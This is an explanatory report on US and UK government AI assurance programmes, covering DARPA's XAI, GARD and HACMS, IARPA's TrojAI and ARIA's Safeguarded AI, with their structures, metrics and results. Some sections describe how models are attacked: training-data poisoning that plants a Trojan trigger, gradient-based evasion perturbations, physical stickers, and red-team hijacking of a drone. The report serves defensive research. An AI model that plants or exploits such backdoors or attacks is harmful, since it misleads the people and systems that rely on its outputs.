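# Fixed-term government research programmes on AI assurance and their end results

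## How a fixed-term government research programme works

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. The evidence may be test results, a mathematical proof, or a written argument that draws on both. Since 2016, government agencies in the United States and Britain have funded some of this work through fixed-term programmes. Each programme is a set of research contracts, grants or prizes with one stated goal, one budget and an end date. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran Explainable AI (XAI), Assured Autonomy, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) and the AI Cyber Challenge. IARPA, its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running Safeguarded AI, which is due to finish at the end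 of 2027.

The agencies fund this research because systems that learn from data are hard to verify. An engineer can read an ordinary program and check it against a specification, but nobody wrote down what each of the millions of numbers in a neural network is for. In slides from 2020, Scherlis of DARPA pointed to machine learning's "fragility, opacity, and dynamism" and called for evidence that would support accreditation, the official approval of a system for use.

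Programmes address different concerns. In DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the typical user is an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation and needs to know why the algorithm made it. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives an example of sabotage in which an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data, labelled as speed limit signs, and can later make a self-driving car drive through a junction by putting a sticky note on a stop sign. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* addresses a newer concern, which is that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it.

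### From a pitch to an end date

One official, the programme manager, designs and steers each DARPA programme. Kathleen Fisher, who held the job from 2011 to 2014, describes it in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). DARPA has roughly 100 programme managers, whose badges carry an expiry date at most six years away. A new manager's first task is to get a programme approved, usually by answering eight questions written by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. They include what the manager is trying to do ("using absolutely no jargon"), how people do it today, who cares, what it will cost and how long it will take. The last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success, so the manager has to think about measurement before any research begins. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the idea to the agency's leaders and thirty more to answer their questions. The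 leaders either approve the programme or send the manager back to rework the idea.

After a programme is approved, its manager writes the solicitation, a public document that states the programme's goals, structure and measures and invites proposals. DARPA usually issues it as a Broad Agency Announcement, and *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) is a typical example. GARD was to find defences against adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a model's inputs or training data that make it err. DARPA divided the work into two technical areas, one for theory and defences and one for a testbed on which to try the defences. It allotted 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. The first phase dealt with a single sensor, such as one camera, the second with several sensors, and the third with mixed sensors and defences that adapt to the attack. Numerical targets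 rose from phase to phase. DARPA also excluded some work, such as inventing new attacks, and asked teams to defend only against published ones.

The teams that win the work are called performers. A panel of government experts helps the manager judge proposals against criteria in the solicitation. DARPA can accept any number of proposals, or none, and can fund only part of a proposal. To keep the results objective, DARPA did not let a team that won work on GARD's defences also build the testbed. The process takes most of a year. For GARD, DARPA published the solicitation in February 2019, took proposals until April, and told bidders to assume a start on 1 December.

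The manager then monitors the work. GARD's performers had to join a monthly call with DARPA, submit monthly accounts and quarterly technical reports, and meet twice a year for evaluation, with the main evaluation towards the end of each phase. Fisher says the manager looks for teams that need help working together, approaches "no longer worth pursuing", and technology that might be ready for transition, which means handover to an organisation that will use or maintain it. Some of this handover is planned in advance. XAI's performers had to deliver software libraries and toolkits at the end, and GARD's testbed had to be in a form that other organisations could use.

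A programme's end date does not depend on its success. In 2016, according to DARPA's *Our Research*, programmes lasted three to five years on average, after which the agency moved its resources to other priorities. The managers and their support staff typically moved on as well and might "no longer be available to answer questions about their work", which makes it harder to find out later what a programme achieved. A later programme can still pursue an unmet goal. The innovation-policy scholars William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, whose view appears in *The DARPA Model*, describe "multigenerational programs", in which promising results lead to follow-on work, while DARPA ends or redirects research that fails.

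### What a phase gate means in a contract

A phase gate is a review at the end of a phase, when the agency can continue, change or stop the work. How easily the agency can stop depends on what it has already bought.

In the GARD solicitation, DARPA reserved the right to fund work in increments, to split awards into "pre-priced options", and to attach options for continued work to the end of one or more phases. An option is future work that both sides price at signing but only the government can decide to buy. Suppose a team's contract covers Phase 1 and treats Phases 2 and 3 as options. If Phase 1 goes badly, the agency lets the options lapse and the contract ends. If it goes well, the agency exercises the Phase 2 option at the agreed price, without a new competition or negotiation. Incremental funding is a looser control. The contract covers the longer job, but the agency releases the money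 in instalments and can withhold the next one.

DARPA scheduled GARD's Phase 2 review for month 29, which left about a month to decide on Phase 3 before Phase 2 was due to end. It also asked bidders to break their costs down by phase. TrojAI had a simpler structure, with a base year followed by one option year, but the U.S. Army Research Office, which issued the solicitation with IARPA, expected the performers to stay for both.

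For XAI, DARPA asked bidders to plan "a four-year base program effort". The base is the part of a contract that both sides commit to at the start. A long base gives a university team enough certainty to hire doctoral students and lets it spend the first year on groundwork that might look poor at an early go/no-go review. The agency gets continuity, but to drop a team halfway, it has to end a running contract or withhold its funding.

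The two arrangements differ less than they appear to. DARPA reserved the same rights in both solicitations, including the right to fund work in increments or with options. So although proposers had to plan and price their work for a four-year base, DARPA had not promised anyone four years of funding. Whether a performer's contract included options would depend on the individual award. XAI's phase boundary, at 18 months, mainly marked a change in testing. Until then, each team demonstrated its system on problems it chose itself, and for the remaining 30 months it used common problems defined by a government evaluator.

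At a gate, the programme manager makes a judgement based on the scores rather than applying the targets automatically. DARPA wrote in the GARD solicitation that it would consider a met or missed target alongside other measures, such as the computation required, because a defence could meet its target and still need too much computation to be practical. Outsiders usually see the targets beforehand and the published papers afterwards, but seldom the judgement.

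### How ARIA differs

The UK government set out the case for ARIA in its policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), as part of an ambition to make the country a "science superpower". ARIA's Programme Directors do much the same job as DARPA's programme managers, and its funded teams, called Creators, correspond to DARPA's performers.

ARIA starts a programme with a thesis rather than a solicitation like DARPA's. An ARIA director first picks a broad area, called an "opportunity space", and collects comments on it from researchers. The director then publishes the programme thesis, which, according to ARIA, sets out the objectives and approach of the proposed programme. In it, the director argues for what is worth building and why, and invites comments from anyone. The bidding rules, which fill much of a DARPA solicitation, come later, in separate calls for each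 part of the work.

A thesis can also leave much undecided. In the May 2026 version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Programme Director Nora Ammann lists questions the team is "still trying to figure out", including whether to hold another funding call in 2027. She defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points during the programme's lifetime", meaning demonstrations on systems that matter and a toolkit that makes them possible. The thesis has no equivalent of GARD's table of scores for each phase.

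Directors have wide latitude to act on such a document, with "full discretion over the projects they support", according to the trade publication ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. The same article lists seed grants, equity stakes and prizes among the agency's tools, though ARIA says in *How we work* that it takes no equity itself, keeps no intellectual property rights and generally asks for no matching money. ARIA also buys research through ordinary public procurement. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2024), for example, is a contract notice for the programme's theory work. The mix of grants and contracts does not really set ARIA apart, since DARPA also allowed for grants in GARD, though it ruled them out for XAI.

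The larger difference is that a director can revise the programme when their view changes. ARIA published a new thesis for Safeguarded AI in 2026, with renumbered technical areas, after cancelling one of the original ones. This freedom is useful because AI moves quickly, but it also makes the programme harder to assess, since an outsider has to decide which version of the goal to judge it against.

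### HACMS, a completed programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is an example of the whole cycle, and several people in the later programmes refer back to it. Its subject was formal verification, not AI. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a system meets a written specification. Fisher conceived HACMS, got it funded and managed it for its first half. It cost $80 million over four and a half years.

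*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the goal as creating vehicle software that remote attackers could not break into. The programme assumed that an attacker had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access, and that the hardware worked correctly. Researchers developed their tools on open vehicles, such as a hobbyist quadcopter, and experts with access to restricted vehicles then applied the tools to those. The air team's restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

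Before the researchers changed anything, a "Red Team" of professional attackers spent six weeks attacking the vehicles to set a baseline. They found serious vulnerabilities in every one. For example, they could take over the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Three 18-month phases followed. At the end of each, the researchers had to return working vehicles to the Red Team, which checked that they still functioned as intended and then attacked them again.

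In Phase 1 the air team replaced most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The team proved, among other things, that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team had six weeks and all the source code, and failed to break in. The new quadcopter did not yet do everything the old one had done. About 80% of its satellite-guided route-following worked.

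Phase 2 tested a setup closer to a real vehicle, in which verified and unverified software share a computer. The researchers isolated the two using seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, and gave the Red Team full administrator control of the unverified side. In one test, the Red Team attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the flight controls were unaffected. The helicopter also flew with the new code, 18 months ahead of plan, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Phase 3 added protection against a disloyal mechanic or a camera that arrived with malware on it, and the researchers began studying how to apply the tools to ground robots, satellites and other military systems. In the culminating test in 2017, according to Fisher, the Red Team attacked the helicopter in mid-air with two pilots on board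 and failed again.

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran or worked for the agency that funded the work, and a failed attack shows only that particular attackers failed in the time they had. Two facts make the result more persuasive. The Red Team had broken into the same kinds of vehicle before the work began, so its attacks before and after can be compared. In 2021, DARPA also invited anyone at the hacking conference DEF CON to break into the quadcopter wirelessly, and nobody did.

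A proof holds only while its assumptions hold, and HACMS left out faulty hardware and could not stop an enemy from jamming the radio link. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. A testing tool still found bugs in a part of it that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware. Proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write, but its proof ran to about 480,000 lines and took eleven more. Fisher and colleagues advised verifying only the parts on which everything else depends.

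The line of work continued after HACMS, which heads a list of eight software-assurance programmes in DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day Presentation* (2024). Fisher now leads ARIA. Ammann cites HACMS as the demonstration that verified software can survive sustained attack on real systems, but adds that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with system size. Safeguarded AI is a bet that AI can reduce that effort.

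HACMS engineers could define a requirement exactly, such as discarding any message that had no credentials. Most AI assurance programmes lack this advantage because it is much harder to define exactly what it means to recognise a stop sign, and a proof requires an exact definition.

### The six programmes

The table gives starting goals and planned dates. Safeguarded AI's goal comes from its original 2024 thesis. DARPA left the level of funding open in the XAI and GARD solicitations, so neither document contains a total. ARIA gives a single figure for Safeguarded AI. A dash means the table gives no official total.

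| Programme | Agency | Dates | Stated goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | Solicitation 2016; work planned for 2017–2021 | Enable users to understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems | — |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Solicitation 2017 | Provide continuing assurance for vehicles and other physical systems that learn | — |
| GARD | DARPA | Solicitation 2019; 48 months planned from December 2019 | Develop theory, general defences and a testbed against attacks that deceive machine learning | — |
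| TrojAI | IARPA, with the U.S. Army Research Office | Solicitation 2019; two years planned | Detect whether an attacker has hidden a Trojan in a finished AI model | — |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Build AI systems that find and repair software flaws automatically | Paid as prizes |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees | £59 million |

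## Explainable AI: goals set in 2016 and results reported in 2021

Explainable AI (XAI) was the earliest of the six programmes. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the agency's definition of an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. David Gunning created the programme and managed it until 2019, and David Aha then led its evaluation team.

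Nobody had an exact definition of a good explanation, so XAI researchers had to work out what to measure while building the systems they would evaluate.

### What DARPA asked for in August 2016

Besides the intelligence analyst, DARPA had a second end user in mind, the test operator of a new autonomous system, who has to understand its decisions well enough to judge how to use it on later missions. Neither user built the system or could be expected to read its code.

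The solicitation attributes the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, and a record of those steps could serve as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. Machine learning did better because its models form their own internal representations, which people cannot read. DARPA therefore assumed "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which sort each case through a series of simple questions, were easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA wanted a range of techniques that balanced the two differently, so that developers could choose one that suited the job.

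It suggested three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** keeps the deep neural network but changes it so that it learns features people can recognise. Alternatively, researchers train a second network to produce explanations, much as captioning networks describe pictures.
- **Interpretable models** replace the opaque network with something more structured, such as a compact list of if-then rules or a model of causes and effects.
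- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone and treats it as a black box. An algorithm feeds it inputs, observes the outputs and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. This works on almost any system, but the explanation describes the approximation and may be wrong about the original.

Several development teams would each build a complete system, with a model and an interface that explained it. Each team could work on picking out events of interest in video and other data, controlling a simulated autonomous vehicle, or both. A separate team would study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator.

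The teams would spend the 18 months of Phase 1 on their own problems, then move to common problems. The evaluator would also run existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface on the common problems as a baseline, so that it could measure how accurate each new model was and how much its explanations helped people.

Gunning and Aha listed the programme's initial measures: user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance, appropriate trust and, for "extra credit", the ability to find and correct the system's errors. A mental model is the user's understanding of how the system works, which an experimenter can test by asking the user to predict what the system will do next. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, so an explanation that makes people trust a bad system more counts as a failure.

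None of the milestones set a score that an explanation had to reach. DARPA called measuring the effectiveness of explanations "a research challenge in its own right" and asked each team to propose its own measures for Phase 1.

### What became of the milestones

Work began in May 2017 with 11 development teams and one psychology team. When the programme ended in 2021, Gunning published a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters* with three co-authors who had also worked on it. Matt Turek had taken over as programme manager in 2019, Eric Vorm led the evaluation team in the final year, and Jennifer Wang gave DARPA technical support as a contractor. The table compares the 2016 milestones with the results reported in the retrospective and by Gunning and Aha.

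| Milestone in the solicitation | Due | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate systems on the teams' own problems | Months 6 and 12 | Teams gave initial demonstrations |
| First evaluation, on the teams' own problems | Months 14–16 | Took place in autumn 2018 |
| Second and third evaluations, on common problems | One every 12 months in Phase 2 | Both took place, without the common problems |
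| Summary of psychological theories of explanation | Draft in month 6, final in month 12 | The psychology team produced an extensive literature survey |
| Computational model of explanation | Month 24 | The team produced descriptive models instead |
| Show that the model predicts how well explanations work | Every year of Phase 2 | Fell away with the computational model |
| Software libraries and toolkits | End of Phase 2 | Public XAI Toolkit |

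The programme dropped the common problems because, according to the retrospective, it "quickly became clear" that trying a variety of approaches across many domains would be more valuable. The plan had already become more flexible by 2019, when Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would choose the Phase 2 problems together. The change made sense because a doctor reading an X-ray and an operator planning a drone flight need different explanations, and any single task would have favoured some of the 11 teams' methods over others.

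The change also meant that each team compared its explanations with its own control group, on its own task. With shared tasks and a shared baseline, DARPA could have found out which of its three strategies helped users most and how much accuracy each gave up. The Naval Research Laboratory scored how well the teams had designed their user studies, not how well the explanations worked.

The computational model, software that would predict how well a given explanation would work, was the most ambitious milestone. DARPA planned to check its predictions every year against results from the development teams. If it had succeeded, developers could have discarded weak explanations without recruiting hundreds of people to try them. The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, did not reach this milestone, and in the retrospective Gunning and co-authors call the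 goal "a bridge too far". By 2019, the step listed in the solicitation as "Develop Computational Model" had become "Develop Theoretical Model" in the schedule published by Gunning and Aha.

In the team's descriptive model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model lets the user perform better, and the experience leads to appropriate trust and use. The descriptive model showed researchers what to measure at each step, and the retrospective credits it with making the evaluations effective. Developers could not use it to predict whether a particular heat map would help a particular analyst.

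The programme delivered the toolkit, XAITK, as a public website that gathers its code, papers, reports and lessons. DARPA's original aim had been broader, an open "plug-and-play architecture" whose parts developers could swap. One entry, *Explainable AI self-driving controller*, offers a model from the University of California, Berkeley, that takes in driving video and produces both the car's movements and a sentence describing and explaining them. Training such a model requires descriptions and explanations written by people, and the entry points to a dataset of them.

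### What the teams' experiments found

The programme held three major evaluations, one in Phase 1 and two in Phase 2. The teams' user studies had about 12,700 participants in total. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through it alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. DARPA had planned for this mix in 2016, with frequent cheap tests online and more intensive ones about once a year. Because of the mix, it is hard to tell from the total how many participants resembled an intelligence analyst or a test operator.

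In one of the more informative experiments, the Oregon State University team recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*). The participants watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose which quarter of a map to attack. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with points as the reward.

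The researchers tested two kinds of explanation. A saliency map brightened the parts of the game map that most affected the agent's estimates. "Reward bars" showed how those estimates added up. An ordinary agent of this type calculates a single number, Q(s,a), for the total future points it expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The Oregon State agent calculated six numbers, one for each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. It then added them:

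Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Q₆(s,a)

The agent chose the action with the highest total, and the bars showed the six parts, so the explanation was the agent's actual calculation rather than an approximation of it.

One group saw the saliency maps, one saw the bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its choices. The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither, but the groups that saw only one did not. The bars also revealed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the bars.

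When predicting, however, the people with both explanations did worst at three of the 14 decisions, and the people with none did best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations used simpler rules, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people with no explanation predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the session. The same explanation could help at one decision and hinder at another, which helps to show why a computational model was so hard to build, although the game was much simpler than a military task.

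A second experiment, reported in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), found no benefit from explanations. The researchers were mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which belonged to the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, though their paper lists DARPA among several funders without naming XAI. They studied visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about a picture, such as "How many people are there?" They asked 280 Mechanical Turk workers to predict either whether the model would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test.

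Some workers saw the model's confidence in its top five answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw maps of the words and image regions to which the model gave the most weight, or a heat map made by a popular technique called Grad-CAM. None of these made a statistically significant difference. Telling people what the model had done after each practice question raised their accuracy at predicting its exact answer from 21% to 51%, and their accuracy at predicting whether it would be right from about 63% to about 76%. People learned, for instance, that the model was bad at counting and tended to answer "no" when asked if it was raining.

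The 280 workers were spread over many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The comparison with feedback is still hard to dismiss, because the same design easily detected that feedback worked. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations, which they saw as a danger.

Another XAI team, from the University of California, San Diego, and the research institute SRI International, got a better result on the same kind of task. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), explanations helped participants predict whether the system would be accurate, especially when its answer was wrong. Explanations are most valuable in those cases, because a user who follows a correct answer without understanding it loses little. The two studies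 used different systems and different explanations, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Shared test problems could have shown which difference mattered.

The Palo Alto Research Center's team tried to teach people which of two drones would do better on a mission. In Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), *Explaining autonomous drones*, explanations given after each decision had "only a small effect". The team concluded that explanations would probably be more useful earlier, while a person and an AI are still working out the decision together.

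Berkeley researchers went beyond explanation and built a driving model that could take advice. The model, presented in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), describes the scene in words ("the road is wet"), turns the description into a command ("slow down"), and then plans the car's path accordingly. In a simulator, the car had to stop at a red light, at a red light in heavy rain, and at a stop marking. It failed in the rain and at the stop marking, but failed less often when the researchers supplied the missing observation, such as "there is a stop sign".

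They then asked 20 people to rate their trust in the car on a five-point scale. Seeing the car's explanations raised trust slightly compared with seeing only its driving, and seeing it take advice as well raised trust significantly. The retrospective calls the result "intriguing", and Turek listed it among the programme's main findings. The result only weakly supports a general conclusion, because the group was small and those who saw the car take advice also saw it drive better afterwards, so they may have trusted the better driving. The study also measured how much people trusted the car rather than whether their trust was appropriate, and a slight rise in trust is not obviously an improvement when the car fails to stop in heavy rain.

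Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) drew broader lessons from the user studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. The mental effort of interpreting explanations could make people perform worse. These lessons fit the Oregon State and SRI results well. They also show that people can like an explanation that slows them down, which makes satisfaction a poor substitute for the other measures.

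Some teams had problems before their work reached users. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the lessons learned by the team led by the company Charles River Analytics. Many of the reinforcement-learning agents that seemed to perform well were "extremely brittle" and poorly suited to explanation. People also formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them, so an explanation has to correct the wrong model as well as provide a right one.

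By the end of the programme, its definition of a user had also widened. Besides people who use a system in their work, Turek's slides include developers, who use explanations to find faults, and regulators, who need to know whether decisions meet the rules. Gunning and co-authors conclude that there is "no universal solution", because different users need different explanations.

### The claim that explainability can improve performance

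The programme began with the assumption that making a system more explainable makes it less accurate. In the retrospective, Gunning and co-authors report "evidence that explainability can improve performance". They suggest that training a system to explain itself gives it extra information to learn from, which helps it form better representations of the world. They add that this may not hold in every case.

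Berkeley's driving model offers some support. Kim and colleagues compared it with a version that took only four fixed commands, such as turning or merging. On the dataset they used, training on written observations and actions cut the median error in the car's predicted path from 1.35 metres to 0.81 when the model was also given the car's speed. Without the speed, the error fell only from 2.28 metres to 2.14.

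Turek's main example was Guided Zoom, another technique from the Berkeley-led team. It uses an explanation algorithm to find the evidence behind an image classifier's decision, compares it with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and corrects the decision if the two do not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a dataset of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains removed about 11% to 15% of the original errors, which is useful when the categories look alike.

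However, Guided Zoom uses explanation to check the classifier's first guess. It does not show that training a model to explain itself makes it more accurate, or that users understood anything better. These examples also do not overturn the original trade-off, which mainly compared different types of model, such as decision trees and deep networks. DARPA illustrated the trade-off with a chart of accuracy against explainability. Gunning and Aha called the chart "notional", meaning that it was not plotted from measurements, and Turek's 2021 version kept that label. The evidence supports the retrospective's modest claim that explainability *can* improve accuracy, but the programme never measured how often it does or how much accuracy is usually lost by making a model explainable.

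"Performance" can also mean how well a person does with the system's help. Turek reported that a person using a Carnegie Mellon University tool identified sabotaged image classifiers better than the automated methods available in September 2020. This is a good use of explanation, but the user is an expert looking for faults in a model rather than an analyst acting on its advice.

### Independent evidence on human decisions

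The best recent test of whether explanations improve decisions comes from outside the programme. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, University of Bamberg, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. It included only experiments that had a control group and scored people's decisions as right or wrong.

The analysis covers two separate questions. The first is whether people do better with an AI's advice and an explanation than with no help. They do, by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help does better than about 70% of people without it. But much of that benefit could come from the advice alone.

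For people who already had the AI's advice, adding an explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. On the same assumption, the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that highlight important inputs, those that show what would have changed the answer, and those that give similar examples.

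These results do not directly contradict the XAI teams' findings. Haag excluded studies like those at Oregon State, Georgia Tech and San Diego, which asked people to predict what a model would do. In terms of the psychology team's model, those experiments tested whether explanations improve a user's understanding, while Haag tested whether they improve the decisions that follow. Better understanding does not guarantee better decisions. In a study Turek described, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition.

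The user DARPA originally had in mind had to act on a recommendation, so the second step matters most for them. Haag's average suggests that adding explanations to the advice helps such people only a little. The benefit could still be larger than average on hard cases or when the AI is wrong, where the XAI teams reported the most help.

Even the small average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poor randomisation and selective reporting. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports Gunning and co-authors' firmest claim in 2021, that only carefully designed user studies can show whether an explanation works.

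## GARD: numerical targets for resisting adversarial attacks

DARPA set 18 target scores for GARD, with two for each of three kinds of data in each of three phases. It set no score that an XAI explanation had to reach. Targets were easier to set for GARD because a classifier either recognises a stop sign or does not, while people can disagree about whether an explanation is good.

Hava Siegelmann, the programme's first manager, wanted machine learning to be "safe and incapable of being deceived", according to DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Siegelmann left the agency unexpectedly before the research started. Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the programme and its targets.

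### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a photograph *x* the label *y*. The attacker looks for a small change, δ, that makes the classifier give *x* + δ a different label.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for δ efficiently. Developers train a neural network by calculating how changes to its internal numbers, or weights, would affect its error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The attacker does the same calculation for the pixels and adjusts them to increase the error. After enough small adjustments, the classifier may label the picture as a different object, even though it looks the same to a person. Researchers usually cap the size of δ. One common cap lets each pixel's colour values change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

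DARPA distinguished attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A blind attacker can do neither, and has to develop the attack on another model and hope it works on the target. Blind attacks had received little study, but DARPA considered them important because they defeat any defence that relies on keeping the model secret.

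Attackers can also change the physical scene, for example with a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. Cleaning up the digital image may not help, because the sticker is part of the scene the camera recorded.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data instead. TrojAI's stop signs with yellow squares are an example. GARD researchers built a software testbed called Armory. Its *Scenarios* describes a GARD test scenario in which a traffic-sign recogniser needs continual retraining on data from less trustworthy suppliers. In one version, the attacker alters some pictures almost invisibly and leaves every label correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

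The leading defence against evasion in 2019 was adversarial training, which the solicitation calls the Madry defence, after the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. Developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the model's average error, or loss *L*, as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that do this in the worst case:

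minimise over θ the average of [ the largest *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) for any allowed δ ]

DARPA liked that this training protects against any attack that stays within the chosen cap, however the attacker finds δ. But the training was slow, and it protects only against the kind of change the developers allowed for. A model trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel can still fail when a sticker completely changes a few of them.

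### The three objectives

DARPA described an arms race that the defenders were losing. Researchers kept breaking the defences that others published, and the field had become "increasingly pessimistic". Some theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable.

GARD had three objectives. The first was a theory of why models are vulnerable and in which situations they can be defended. The second was defences that would work against broad categories of attack, and DARPA refused to fund research aimed only at stopping a specific attack. The third was a way to test defences in realistic scenarios, each with its own assumptions about what the attacker knows and what resources both sides have.

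DARPA planned stronger attackers for each phase. Phase 2 added black-box attacks and combinations of attacks, and Phase 3 added white-box attacks. Every team developing defences had to work on still images as well as sound, video or both. DARPA wanted image datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, because much earlier work had used datasets too simple to be informative. It also planned at least one physical-world test per phase.

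Draper later counted about 15 partners, with universities doing most of the work on defences. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award.

### DFOM and DIBD

DARPA built its targets from four accuracies, each a number between 0 and 1:

- **N** is the model's accuracy without an attack.
- **P** is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
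- **B** is its accuracy under attack with an existing "baseline" defence.
- **M** is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The attack therefore costs N − P. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of this loss that the new defence recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A useless defence scores 0, and a defence that cancels the attack completely scores 1. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defence's gain with the baseline's gain:

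DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

A score of 1 means that the new defence is no better than the existing one.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and an attack reduces this to 10%. A baseline defence raises it to 30%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The DFOM is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.5, and the DIBD is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 2. The new defence recovers half of the lost accuracy, twice as much as the baseline.

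DARPA set these targets, with the DFOM before the slash and the DIBD after it:

| Data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.7 / 10 | Above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.7 / 10 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

The defence in the example would pass the Phase 1 test for images but fail the Phase 2 test. To meet the final DFOM target, it would have to keep the classifier's accuracy above 86% under attack.

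That target is even stricter than it looks, because defences often slightly reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a model is seldom more accurate under attack than when it isn't being attacked. If a defence in the example reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 90% to 85%, the model would almost certainly miss the final target whatever the attacker did.

DARPA used two measures because a high DFOM may only mean that the attack was easy to stop, whereas the DIBD compares two defences against the same attack. DARPA therefore thought the DIBD was better for comparing results across scenarios. It also listed a simpler measure, N − M, which is the accuracy still lost with the defence in place, but warned that a team could make this look good by testing against a weak attack.

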